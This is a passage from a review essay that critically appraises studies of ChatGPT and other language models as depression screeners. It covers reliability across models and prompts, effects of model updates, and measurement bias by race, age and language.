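| PHQ-9, 9 or more | 7 | 1 |

Jin and colleagues base their main comparison on cut-offs of 3 for ChatGPT and 5 for the PHQ-9. They chose the cut-offs that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in these same 115 people, so both tests would probably do somewhat worse in a new group. The established cut-offs are 4 for the Beck questionnaire and 10 for the PHQ-9.

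The main comparison is uncertain because the study had only 28 cases. ChatGPT's sensitivity was 89% (plausible range about 73% to 96%) and the PHQ-9's was 71% (about 53% to 85%), a difference of five people. Even if ChatGPT found everyone the PHQ-9 found plus those five, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.06. The researchers planned their sample size to test ChatGPT's agreement with the diagnosis, not to compare it with the PHQ-9.

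The rest of the table is more favourable to ChatGPT. At the cut-offs where each test wrongly flagged two people, ChatGPT detected 22 of the 28 cases and the PHQ-9 detected 8, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The AUC was 0.95 for ChatGPT and 0.86 for the PHQ-9. In this group, the ChatGPT assessment was probably more accurate than the PHQ-9.

But the PHQ-9 that ChatGPT beat did much worse than most clinics would expect. The 28 people with depression scored an average of only 6.5 points on it, and a cut-off of 10 would have found at most 7 of them (25%), compared with 85% in the pooled studies. One reason is that the researchers did not invite 12 people with severe depression, because nobody had yet shown that the chatbot was safe for them. Some participants may also have played down their symptoms on the form, or the psychiatrists may have diagnosed depression in people with fairly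 mild symptoms.

The study also can't show whether the result was due to the conversation. ChatGPT asked the Beck questions, which concern mood and thoughts, while the PHQ-9 also covers sleep, appetite and energy. Perhaps the Beck questions suited these patients better and would have worked just as well on paper. Testing this would have required the 115 participants to complete the written Beck questionnaire too. Another 67 students did try both versions, but only to compare satisfaction. They rated the ChatGPT version slightly higher, at 20.3 against 19.5 out of 25.

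Both tests probably seemed more accurate because the study excluded anyone whose main diagnosis was another mental disorder. People with anxiety or PTSD are among the hardest to distinguish from people with depression. Of the people ChatGPT flagged, 71% had depression. That share would fall to 46% in a population where 10% of people are depressed, if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

ChatGPT agreed with the clinical diagnosis for 88.7% of the 115 people, and the PHQ-9 for 82.6% (95 people). The abstract makes the gap look larger by giving the PHQ-9's agreement as 71.4%, which is its sensitivity.

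One reason to wait for a larger study is that the correlation between ChatGPT's scores and the PHQ-9 fell from 0.93 in the project's pilot to 0.45 in the study of 115 people. Jin, Bi and colleagues posted the pilot in 2024 under almost the same title. It analysed 20 people, 5 of them depressed, and found a perfect AUC of 1.00, which the researchers themselves did not expect to last.

Other chatbots ask the PHQ-9's own questions. *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one such chatbot with 132 adults. HopeBot can explain an item that someone finds unclear, which could help with the ambiguous word "bothered" if its explanations are consistent. But the study compared HopeBot only with the self-completed form. If someone scores 8 on the form and 12 with HopeBot, the chatbot may have corrected a misunderstanding or led them to give higher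 answers. Morales Gil and colleagues reviewed a study of 200 people in which a ChatGPT version of the PHQ-9 had an AUC of 0.96, but the reference was again the ordinary PHQ-9.

These studies support using a chatbot to deliver a questionnaire to people who prefer a conversation. The evidence that this improves the detection of depression comes from 28 cases at one centre.

### Adding text to a questionnaire

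A service that already uses the PHQ-9 could keep it and add an open question. This would be easier to justify than replacing the form, because the answers would only need to help classify some of the people the form misclassifies.

The boldest claim for this approach comes from work in progress that Sikström and colleagues cited in their own 2023 study of response formats. They wrote that combining word responses with rating scales had roughly halved missed diagnoses of depression and anxiety without increasing false alarms. They compared the results with "criteria related to DSM-5", apparently people's own reports of their symptoms rather than a clinician's interview. That work doesn't seem to have been published since, so readers can't check its sample or how the researchers fitted and tested the combined score.

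The same article cites other work in which text and rating scales together agreed more closely with MINI interviews than rating scales alone did, but adds that the claim needs further support.

If the halving were real, it would be useful. Among 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, it would cut the PHQ-9's missed cases from 15 to 7 or 8. But the share of people screening positive who have depression would rise only from 39% to 41%, because the 135 false alarms would remain.

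In *Question-based computational language approach outperform ratings scale*, Tabesh, Mirström and colleagues report that a score combining free-text answers with questionnaires separated depression from anxiety with an effect size of 1.39. Models that used the individual answers to the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 had effect sizes of 0.86 and 0.91, respectively. Telling the two conditions apart is useful after a positive screen, but it is a different task from finding depressed people among patients who mostly have neither condition.

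In their results, people's descriptive words separated the two conditions better than the questionnaires' total scores did, but lost that advantage when software could use each questionnaire answer separately. Researchers who give a model hundreds of numbers from a paragraph and only one from the PHQ-9 may therefore credit free text with an advantage that comes from the more detailed analysis. To measure what the text adds, researchers would need to fit one model to the nine PHQ-9 answers and another to the same answers plus the text, then test both on new people who have had a diagnostic interview.

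## How consistent language-model ratings are

Building a language-model rater involves several choices, including the model and the scoring rule. If other reasonable choices would change many patients' results, the score depends on the software as well as the patient. Psychiatrists had a similar problem with human raters, and their results provide a benchmark for software.

### How well clinicians agree

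In the earliest studies of psychiatric diagnosis, from 1949 onwards, two psychiatrists agreed hardly more often than chance, according to *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*. A study published in 1971 showed films of diagnostic interviews with eight patients to large audiences of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The two groups disagreed sharply about some of the patients. The Americans had a much broader concept of schizophrenia, which included part of what the British regarded as depression. Everyone had watched the same films, so the disagreement came from the raters.

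The wider US–UK project also found that the differences shrank when psychiatrists used a standardised structured interview and shared diagnostic criteria, as *The psychiatric interview* describes. The DSM adopted explicit criteria in its third edition in 1980, and that edition's field trials reported an overall kappa of 0.72.

The later field trials for the DSM-5 gave less reassuring results. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, and their kappa for major depression was 0.28, which *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* describes as "questionable". If each clinician diagnosed depression in 30% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean the second clinician confirmed only about half of the first one's diagnoses. Agreement was lower for depression than for several other disorders in these trials. Florian Seemüller, in *DSM-5*, a collection of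 psychiatrists' views, gives kappas of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 0.56 for bipolar I disorder.

Clinicians agree much more closely when they judge the same recording. In *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, an experienced second rater watched a tenth of the videotaped structured interviews, and the kappa for major depression was 0.84. Agreement is also higher when the questions are standardized. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports a kappa of 0.77 for 60 people who had the same computer-assisted interview twice. Much of the disagreement in the DSM-5 trials may therefore have come from clinicians asking different questions and patients giving different answers on different days.

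In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) had 1,038 doctors in 19 countries diagnose one or two of nine written cases from a list of 30 diagnoses, with no interview. Two doctors who read the same case agreed only about 55% of the time. Most of the disagreement was over the cases of schizophrenia and related disorders. For the depression case, 88% chose a depressive disorder.

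Language models rating the same transcript, like people rating the same recording, all work from one interview. The fairest human comparison is therefore the 0.84 from shared recordings, not the 0.28 from separate interviews.

### Separating the person from the rater

Generalizability theory divides the variation in a set of scores by source. Suppose one rater scores two patients 5 and 9, and another scores them 9 and 13. The second rater is always 4 points higher, and the patients also differ by 4 points, so half of the variation comes from the raters and half from the patients.

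Now suppose the second rater gives the same two patients 13 and 9. Both patients average 9, so the scores show no stable difference between them. Half of the variation still comes from the second rater's higher scores. The other half is an interaction between patient and rater, because the raters disagree about which patient is more depressed.

If a clinic only wants to rank patients, a rater who is always 4 points higher does no harm. The relevant measure is

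person variance / (person variance + interaction variance)

With a fixed cut-off, the rater's general level matters too, so it belongs in the denominator:

person variance / (person variance + interaction variance + rater variance)

This second measure is called dependability. In the first example, the measure for ranking is 1 and dependability is 0.5.

### 880 raters for the same interviews

Baihan Lin applied this theory to software in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*. The study used the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews, in which 57 participants had a positive screen (a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more). Lin crossed 11 open models with several other choices:

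- five instructions: fill in the PHQ-8 for the participant, rate as an experienced psychiatrist, count only symptoms the participant reports, answer as if you were the participant, or use every cue, including tone
- two versions of the transcript: the participant's words alone or the whole conversation
- four ways to answer: a digit for each symptom, a letter for each symptom, the same letters in reverse order, or one overall total
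- two scoring rules

A model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the two scoring rules use these probabilities differently. If the probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, one rule takes the most likely answer, 1, and the other takes the average weighted by probability, 1.6. Together, the choices produce 11 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 880 language-model raters.

Lin calculated the sources of variation for the 330 raters that added up eight symptom scores with the weighted average.

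| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model and answer format in combination | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between participants | 10.5% |
| Participant and model in combination | 8.1% |
| Instruction | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Everything else | 22.0% |

The choice of model accounted for nearly three times as much variation as stable differences between participants. Including every interaction that involves participants raises their share of the variation to only 31%.

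The dependability of a single rater was 0.11. Averaging across all the models, instructions, formats and transcript versions raised it only to 0.55 and cost far more. Even the averaged scores explained only 53% of the variation in PHQ-8 totals.

These shares depend on which raters are compared. Some of the 11 models are very small and inaccurate, and a clinic would be unlikely to choose them. When Lin left out each developer's models in turn, the ratio of model variation to participant variation ranged from 1.9 to 6.3. The size of the ratio is therefore uncertain, but model choice mattered more than differences between participants in every version.

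### Ranking and calibration

Of the 880 raters, 540 ranked participants reasonably well, with an AUC of at least 0.70. Yet two raters drawn at random from those 540 disagreed on the screening result for an average of 40% of participants, compared with about 50% if they had decided by coin toss.

For example, two of the 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80 in a typical configuration. The table shows the results each would give for 100 people like those in the study, including 30 with a positive PHQ-8 screen.

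| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Positive screens found, of 30 | 16 | 29 |
| Positive screens missed | 14 | 1 |
| Others wrongly flagged, of 70 | 8 | 51 |

Qwen misses almost half of the people it should flag, while Mistral flags most of the people it shouldn't, sending them for an assessment they don't need. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not reflect this difference in calibration. Near the middle of the range, a rater flagged another 13 people per 100 for each extra point in its average score.

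If one rater flags 24 people and another flags 80, they must disagree about at least 56 people. They disagree about exactly 56 if the second rater flags all 24 of the people the first did. If the second rater misses 4 of those 24, they disagree about 56 + 2 × 4 = 64. Lin split the average disagreement of 40% in this way and found that 38 percentage points came from raters flagging different numbers of people. The lenient raters generally flagged the same people as the strict ones, along with many others.

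Differences in calibration don't fully explain the disagreement between raters. A rater that flags nearly everyone leaves little room for disagreement about who ranks highest, so Lin had each rater select its 57 highest-scoring participants, matching the number with a positive PHQ-8 screen. Accurate raters still made different decisions about 18% of the 189 participants. On average, 17 of the 57 participants on one rater's list were missing from another's.

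### Small choices with large effects

Lin measured the effect of each choice by comparing pairs of raters that differed only in that choice. The table shows the median share of participants whose result changed, first with the usual cut-off of 10 and then with every rater selecting the same number of people.

| Change | Cut-off of 10 | Same number selected |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a psychiatrist's rating | 7% | 8% |
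| Include the interviewer's words | 11% | 17% |
| Reverse the answer letters | 20% | 21% |
| Treat unmentioned symptoms as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Ask for one total, not eight ratings | 24% | 15% |
| Use a different model | 35% | 25% |

In one version, A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day", and the other version reversed the letters. The reversal should have made no difference, but it changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points, up or down, for the typical model. The largest change was 85 points.

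A likely reason is that models pick certain letters more often, whatever the letters stand for. If a model picks A too often, its scores fall when A means "not at all" and rise when A means "nearly every day". If this shifts the score for each of eight symptoms by half a point, the total moves by 4 points. Digits gave better rankings, with a median AUC of 0.78, against 0.71 for letters in the normal order and 0.66 for reversed letters.

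The rule for unmentioned symptoms is different because it involves a real decision about how to interpret a person not mentioning a symptom. When models were told to rate undiscussed symptoms as "not at all", the typical share of people flagged fell by 27 percentage points. Two services that both report "PHQ-8 scores from interviews" could follow opposite rules, which would make their scores impossible to compare.

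### Trauma, talkativeness and ambiguous statements

Among participants below the screening cut-off, those with more PTSD symptoms received positive results more often than others with the same PHQ-8 score. The correlation was 0.36 in the first set of interviews and 0.23 in a second set of 86.

This might mean that the raters mistake trauma for depression, but the study can't establish that. PHQ-8 and PTSD scores correlated at 0.84 in these participants, so the two conditions were very hard to separate. The questionnaire may also have missed some depression in people with trauma.

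Participants who talked more were also more likely to be flagged than others with the same PHQ-8 score (correlations of 0.25 and 0.26). This may be because longer transcripts contain more remarks that could be mistaken for symptoms. If so, a patient could appear to get worse just by talking more as they became comfortable with the interviewer.

A related risk is that a model infers too much from an ambiguous remark. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, gave eight models 604 short accounts of social events that could have innocent or hurtful explanations. When the narrator described the same event but also disclosed symptoms of depression, the share of negative explanations rose from 30% to 39%, and it rose in all eight models.

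The models were explaining other people's behaviour, not rating symptoms, so this is only indirect evidence about depression scores. Explanations about the narrator became slightly more positive after the disclosure. Still, the results suggest that one clear sign of depression can change how a model interprets everything else. GPT-4 inferred appetite problems from a paragraph about stress in the study by Ganesan and colleagues, which is a closer example.

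### Why consistent answers can be wrong

Developers often report high internal consistency as evidence that a rater is reliable. The median Cronbach's alpha of the raters in Lin's study was 0.91, slightly higher than the PHQ-9's in its original validation study. But across raters, alpha was almost uncorrelated with AUC (0.02, and −0.06 in the second set of interviews).

Alpha is high whenever the symptom scores rise and fall together. In a questionnaire, the person answers a separate question about each problem. A language model may instead base all eight symptom scores on one overall estimate of severity. If that estimate depends on how much someone talks, alpha will be high even though the scores are all wrong for the same reason.

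Rewording the instructions was a better check. Raters whose scores stayed similar under different instructions tended to have higher AUCs, with a correlation of 0.71. A clinic could run this check without questionnaire scores. But it is more useful for rejecting unstable raters than for choosing the best one. When Lin picked each model's most stable configuration, it beat a simple default in only 5 of 11 models. That default used the questionnaire's own wording, digits and the participant's words alone.

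### What 40 questionnaires can repair

If raters differ mainly in how high they score, a clinic can adjust the cut-off, but it needs some local patients with both an interview and a PHQ-8 score. Lin drew 40 participants at random and used their PHQ-8 scores to adjust each rater whose AUC among those 40 was at least 0.70. Lin then tested the adjusted raters on the remaining participants. The table shows averages over 200 such draws.

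| Adjustment | Raters disagree | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cut-off of 10) | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Flag the same share as the PHQ-8 | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Predict the PHQ-8 by linear regression | 16% | 75% | 42% | 91% |
| Keep at least 80% of positive screens | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

Flagging the same share of people as the PHQ-8 halved the disagreement and raised the share of correct decisions from 61% to 75%. This is only slightly better than labelling everyone negative, which would have been correct for about 70% of these participants. The adjustment also lowered sensitivity to 56%, so the typical rater missed almost half of the positive screens.

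No adjustment was best on every measure. Linear regression produced the closest agreement, partly because raters that flag few people have fewer chances to disagree, but it also had the lowest sensitivity. A clinic that wants to avoid missed cases would prefer the last rule, although raters disagree more often when using it.

After adjustment, raters still gave opposite results to about one participant in five. A new cut-off can't remove this disagreement because it doesn't change the order of the scores. If one model ranks Maria above James and another ranks James above Maria, a clinic with one appointment will see a different person depending on which model it uses.

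Clinics could also set aside people on whom the raters disagree. When Lin kept only participants on whom at least 80% of the adjusted raters agreed, the majority decision was right 86% of the time. But this excluded 29% of participants, including nearly half of those with positive screens and about a fifth of the others. A clinician would have to assess the people excluded.

An adjustment may not transfer to another setting. Lin took each rater's average error from the first 189 interviews and subtracted it from that rater's scores in the 86 new ones, which had an automated interviewer and automatic transcripts. The old errors were too large for the new interviews, so the typical share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% of participants who had a positive screen. Cut-offs chosen to flag the right share of people transferred better and flagged 37%.

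### How far these results apply

The main findings held in the 86 new interviews, where accurate raters again disagreed on 40% of participants. But both sets of interviews came from the same laboratory, and Lin added the analyses of adjusted cut-offs and equal numbers after seeing the main results.

The models are a bigger limitation. The licence for the interviews required local processing, so Lin used open models with at most 21 billion parameters, and these had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Larger models ranked participants better, so the strongest current models might disagree less. But within the study, better ranking didn't bring stable levels. Qwen2.5 14B, the model with the highest typical AUC (0.85), flagged anywhere from 1% to 82% of participants depending on the other choices.

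The grid also includes combinations that few clinics would use, such as those with reversed letters. Limiting it to digits, weighted averages, summed symptoms, and either the questionnaire's wording or the psychiatrist's left 44 raters, which still disagreed about 31% of participants.

The PHQ-8 is a self-report questionnaire, so a rater that differs from it may occasionally be right. But the raters also disagree with one another, and when two give opposite results, at least one must be wrong. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the study can't show whether clinicians would have agreed more closely than the models did. Clinicians would have had to infer some symptoms too, because Ellie, the virtual interviewer, didn't ask about every symptom on the PHQ-8.

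### Closer agreement in structured interviews

Studies of structured clinical interviews have found much better agreement. Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026), in *The MADRS Pipeline*, tested models on 251 clinical trial interviews. The interviewers followed a script for the MADRS, a clinician-rated depression scale with ten items and a maximum score of 60. With one fixed set of instructions, the total scores from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B each correlated at about 0.85 with expert reviewers' scores. The models' average errors ranged from 4.0 to 4.1 points.

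In Fodor and colleagues' study, the choice of model seems to have made little difference. The script covered every symptom, the instructions defined what the scores meant, and the models were larger than most of Lin's. But they used only one set of instructions, so they couldn't test how much the wording or answer format mattered. Three models with the same average error could also be wrong about different patients.

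Fodor and colleagues, who work for a company that provides services for clinical trials, used GPT-4.1's scores to look for interviews that human raters had scored badly. A correlation of 0.85 was not enough for this task. In a typical test, the model's scores identified 8 of 30 problem interviews and wrongly flagged about 52 of 275 others. The reviewers' own scores identified 24 and wrongly flagged 12, but the reviewers had also used those scores to decide which interviews were a problem.

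Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTS*, compared five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 204 clinical interviews. Their company develops this kind of software. The models rated each symptom on the Hamilton scale using a separate prompt and had to cite evidence before giving a score. Total scores correlated with human ratings at 0.80 to 0.85, but they were systematically too high or too low. The typical error was 3 to 4 points.

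Vail and colleagues then added experts' advice on difficult cases, such as when to ignore insomnia with an obvious outside cause. The average error fell for two models and rose for the other three, including Claude and Gemini. The same instruction can therefore improve one model's calibration and worsen another's, which is the kind of interaction between model and instructions that Lin found. (The abstract gives the best absolute agreement as 0.877, but in the table of results that figure is a correlation, and the best absolute agreement is 0.844.)

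Model choice mattered far more on the anxiety scale that Vail and colleagues also tested. With the same instructions, Gemini was off by 2.2 points on average and an open Llama model by 16.6. Newer models have since replaced the closed ones used in both studies and may do better, but a good result for one model doesn't guarantee that another will do well.

*A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* found the closest agreement of all when GPT-4o rated ten patients whom mental health professionals had scripted and played. Its total Hamilton scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.97 with the scripted scores, compared with 0.99 for human experts. An intraclass correlation resembles an ordinary correlation but also falls when one rater scores everyone higher. In *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), experts who rated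 software-simulated patients on the MADRS had an intraclass correlation of 0.90 with one another.

The intraclass correlation of 0.97 is high in large part because the patients chosen had scripted scores ranging from 2 to 27. With that spread, it corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 points. The same error would give an intraclass correlation of about 0.87 in a group with a standard deviation of 4 points.

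ChatGPT also made mistakes that the total scores didn't show. It matched the script perfectly on 2 of the 21 items, compared with 11 for the experts, and it scored weight loss as 0 for every patient. It sometimes gave 3 points on items with a maximum of 2, and it added up the total incorrectly in 10 of its 30 ratings. Ordinary software can prevent these last two errors by checking that each score is within range and calculating the total.

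These studies are compatible with Lin's. When an interviewer asks about every symptom and the instructions define each score, a capable model can come close to expert ratings. The DAIC-WOZ interviews leave more for the model to infer, so its tendencies affect the score more. High agreement under one configuration also can't show how much the scores would change under another, and few evaluations test this.

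### When the model changes

People may interpret the PHQ-9's questions differently, but the wording stays the same from year to year. A clinic that compares a patient's scores from January and June knows that both came from the same questions and scoring rule.

A language-model rater can change in ways that patients and clinicians cannot see. Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B with different software and in compressed form, which is a common way to save memory. A median of 21% of screening results changed, even though the instructions and transcripts were the same. Switching to the next larger Qwen2.5 model changed 21% to 25% of results, and switching from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B changed 73%. Using automatic instead of manual transcripts usually changed fewer results, with a median of 5%, but changed 37% for one rater.

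By contrast, rerunning the same rater on the same transcripts gave almost exactly the same scores. In one check, only 1 of 500 results changed. Consistent scores from one version of the software are therefore little evidence that the next version will score the same way.

Changing the language model matters most when monitoring patients over time. Suppose a patient scores 14 in March and 9 in May, and the service replaced its model in April. The patient may have improved, or the new model may score everyone 5 points lower. A clinician cannot tell which happened from the two scores or from whether they fall above or below the cut-off.

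Lin recommends treating the system as a new instrument, and testing it again, after any change to the model, its compression, the software that runs it, the transcription or the wording. Services can make this easier by storing transcripts, with patients' permission, and scoring the same ones with the old and new versions. That would reveal a general shift of 5 points and any patients whose rank had changed. The service would still need new questionnaires or clinical interviews to learn which version was more accurate.

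A clinic that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the old version as long as it needs. A clinic that relies on a company's online service may lose access when the company retires the model, so it should plan to run the old and new versions side by side before then.

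## Whether scores mean the same in different groups of people

A clinic that uses one cut-off for everyone assumes that a score of 10 means the same for a man as for a woman, and for a 25-year-old as for a 75-year-old. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, which means that equally depressed people get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to.

Groups can have different average scores on an invariant questionnaire. If women are depressed more often than men, an accurate questionnaire should give women higher scores on average. Bias is the part of a score difference that doesn't come from a difference in depression.

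### How one item can shift the results

Suppose two groups of 100 people are equally depressed. In each group, 22 people would score 10 or more on an unbiased PHQ-9, and 5 would score exactly 9. But many people in one group, including those 5, work nights, so they rate their sleep problems 1 point higher than equally depressed people in the other group. The 5 people now score 10, and this 1-point bias raises the number of positive screens in their group from 22 to 27, an increase of 23%.

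Psychologists call this differential item functioning. *FairTree* (2026) gives the example of a test question that is harder for women than for men of equal ability. To look for it, researchers usually fit a model in which each answer depends on how depressed the person is:

answer = a + b × depression + error

Each item has an a, which sets the general level of its answers, and a b, which sets how steeply they rise with depression. If every item's a and b are the same in two groups, equally depressed people give the same answers on average, whichever group they are in. Strict invariance also requires each item to have the same amount of error in both groups.

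### The PHQ-9 in different groups

The PHQ-9 has mostly passed these tests. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* reports strict invariance across six ethnic groups in the Netherlands, in a sample of 23,182 people. *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* reports invariance by age, sex, education and socioeconomic status in Peru. *Cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the 8-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8)* reports invariance by age, sex, education and ethnicity in Madagascar.

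The exceptions involve particular items. *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale* found that the general level of the sleep item differed between men and women in a national Korean sample. An earlier Dutch study of patients at high risk of depression found that the item on slowed or restless movement worked differently for Surinamese and Dutch men. In the six-group study, that item was split in two because people found it very difficult in a pilot test, so the study's result applies to a slightly altered version of the questionnaire.

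Tests within one translation don't show that two translations are equivalent. *Adaptation to San Martín Quechua and psychometric analysis* reports invariance by age, sex and education among people in Peru who completed a Quechua version, but a score of 10 in Quechua could still mean something different from a 10 in Spanish. Negeri and colleagues had too few studies to compare the PHQ-9's accuracy by language or country.

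These tests also can't detect a bias that affects every item. If people in one group play down all nine symptoms in proportion, their answers look exactly like those of a less depressed group. Only a comparison with something outside the questionnaire, such as a diagnostic interview, could reveal the bias.

Negeri and colleagues compared sensitivity and specificity by sex and age, using semi-structured interviews as the reference standard. Specificity was 1 to 10 percentage points higher in men than in women, depending on the cut-off, with a median difference of 4 points. A 4-point difference means 36 more false positives among 900 people without major depression. Specificity was also 2 to 12 points higher in people aged 60 or older than in younger people, with a median difference of 6 points. Sensitivity was not related to sex or age.

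Apart from biased items, the reason could be that depression is more common in some groups. In these studies, 15% of women and 12% of men had major depression, so symptoms just short of a diagnosis were probably also more common among the remaining women than among the remaining men. Even a perfectly invariant questionnaire would wrongly flag people with such symptoms more often than people with few symptoms. The same reasoning applies to age, since 15% of people under 60 had major depression, compared with 10% of older people.

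The sum of sensitivity and specificity was highest at a cut-off of 11 for women and 9 for men, but these cut-offs improved on a cut-off of 10 by only 1 or 2 points. Negeri and colleagues therefore saw no need for separate cut-offs.

### Physical illness

Physical illness can raise the PHQ-9 score of someone who isn't depressed. A person with heart failure who is tired and sleeps badly nearly every day, and has a poor appetite on more than half the days, would score 8 points. Those three items can add at most 9 points, one short of the usual cut-off of 10. But illness can also disturb concentration, and 2 points for that would bring this person to 10 without any low mood or loss of interest.

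Depression causes the same symptoms, so leaving these items out would miss some of the evidence for it. A clinician can ask when the tiredness began and whether it varies with the illness or with the person's mood, but the total score can't separate symptoms of the illness from symptoms of depression.

It is unclear how often physical illness causes a false positive. Negeri and colleagues couldn't analyse this because they had no data on other illnesses for 41% of participants. Older people are physically ill more often, yet the PHQ-9 was more specific for them, so whatever makes the questionnaire more specific at that age outweighed any effect of illness.

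### Facebook posts by Black and White Americans

For text, the clearest evidence of a difference between groups comes from *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 868 Americans, half Black and half White, who completed the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook posts. The two groups were similar in age and gender. The researchers trained one model on each group's posts and tested both models on both groups. The table shows how each model's predictions correlated with PHQ-9 scores.

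| Model trained on | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The model trained on White participants explained about 15% of the variation in White participants' scores, but less than 2% in Black participants' scores. With 434 people in each group, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

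Training only on Black participants' posts didn't help, so the usual explanation for such gaps, that the training data come mostly from White people, can't fully explain this one. Noise in the questionnaire is also unlikely to be the cause. For noise to explain the gap, the attenuation formula implies that the PHQ-9's reliability among Black participants would have to be about a ninth of its reliability among White participants.

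Black participants' posts contained fewer signs of depression that the models could use. Use of "I", "me" and "my" rose with depression severity only in White participants. Black participants used these words more overall, so a model that treats them as a sign of depression would raise Black people's scores without identifying which of them are depressed. Five topics, including self-criticism and feeling like an outsider, also tracked severity only in White participants.

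The link between "I" and depression may also depend on the language. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no such link among Korean-speaking patients with bipolar disorder, and suggested this may be because Korean speakers often leave out pronouns.

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they didn't measure. In a published reply, *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argues that the setting could be responsible, because Facebook posts are public and people who face prejudice have more reason to keep signs of mental illness for private conversations. He also expects newer language models to do better. Both points are plausible, but his letter contains no new data on them.

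### Attempts to close the gap

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, looked at race and gender in DAIC-WOZ, a set of private interviews about mental health. They gave GPT-4o-mini one labelled interview as an example and asked it to classify the others. The average of its sensitivity and specificity was 84% for African American participants, 69% for Hispanic participants and 66% for White participants.

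This is the opposite of what Rai and colleagues found, as De Freitas's argument might predict. But only nine African American and three Hispanic participants counted as depressed, so one or two people could change the result considerably. The published counts by race also don't add up to the stated total of 184.

Junias and colleagues also tried to reduce group differences in Mental-RoBERTa, a smaller model they had trained on the interviews. One method trained it to improve results for whichever group had the worst results, and another penalised differences between the groups. Each table cell gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent, with specificity calculated from the published averages.

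| Training | African American | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46 / 96 | 0 / 100 | 71 / 80 |
| Improve the worst-served group | 74 / 71 | 88 / 69 | 63 / 67 |
| Penalise differences | 98 / 15 | 100 / 16 | 98 / 16 |

Penalising differences between groups made sensitivity almost equal across them, but only because the model flagged nearly everyone, including about 85% of the people without depression in each group. The model scored almost perfectly on the researchers' fairness measure, which compares only sensitivity. Improving results for the worst-served group was more useful, but it made results worse for White participants. The Hispanic figures come from three people with depression.

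Instructing GPT-4o-mini to treat everyone equally narrowed the gap in sensitivity between women and men from 7 points to 3. The model's average of sensitivity and specificity was still 7 points higher for women, and the instruction had no consistent effect on differences by race.

These results do not settle whether Rai and colleagues' finding holds. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, a 2026 study of written narratives, still calls it "emerging evidence". Tieleman and colleagues cite the correlation of 0.13 among Black participants, but they do not report their main results for conversations with Ash separately by race, age or language.

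### Younger and older adults

Age also affects the words people choose. Sikström, Kelmendi and Persson (2023), in *Assessment of depression and anxiety in young and old*, asked 876 people to describe their mental health and its causes in single words. Software could partly predict a person's age from these words, with a correlation of 0.31. Participants under the median age of 32.5 more often mentioned anxiety and money, while older participants more often mentioned depression and loneliness.

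The researchers conclude that the two age groups need different models. Younger adults may really be more anxious, so a difference in the words the groups use isn't evidence of bias on its own. But a model trained mostly on 25-year-olds could give too little weight to loneliness in a 60-year-old's answer. The study provides little evidence about old age, since its "older" group began at 33 and its oldest participant was 70.

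*Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older language models on spoken answers from people in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam. Participants described something they were looking forward to in the next week, and the models classified them as scoring above or below 10 on the PHQ-8. Accuracy varied more with age than with gender.

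The study gives only a rough idea of these differences. After balancing the data by age or gender, the researchers had 208 recordings for each experiment and kept about 31 for testing, so a single recording could change accuracy by about 3 percentage points. They report that the models generally did best in English, but before that balancing, six of the seven did better in Spanish.

### The same post in two languages

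Giving a model the same text in two languages makes it easier to isolate the effect of language. Xu and Hu (2026) did this in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, using 829 social media posts in English and in Chinese translation. They asked GPT-4o and Qwen3 to rate each writer's depression as minimal, mild, moderate or severe, and compared the ratings with the dataset's severity labels.

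Overall accuracy was similar in the two languages, at 42% to 45%, but the errors differed. GPT-4o underrated depression severity in 43 posts only when they were in Chinese and in 11 only when they were in English. For Qwen3, the figures were 46 and 17. The share of posts underrated was therefore about 4 percentage points higher in Chinese for both models, and the difference was largest for moderate and severe depression, where underrating matters most.

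Both models also gave more stigmatising answers when asked about mental illness in Chinese. Xu and Hu think the two results may be related, but they didn't test whether one causes the other. Translated posts may differ from what Chinese speakers would write, so the effect in real use could be larger or smaller.

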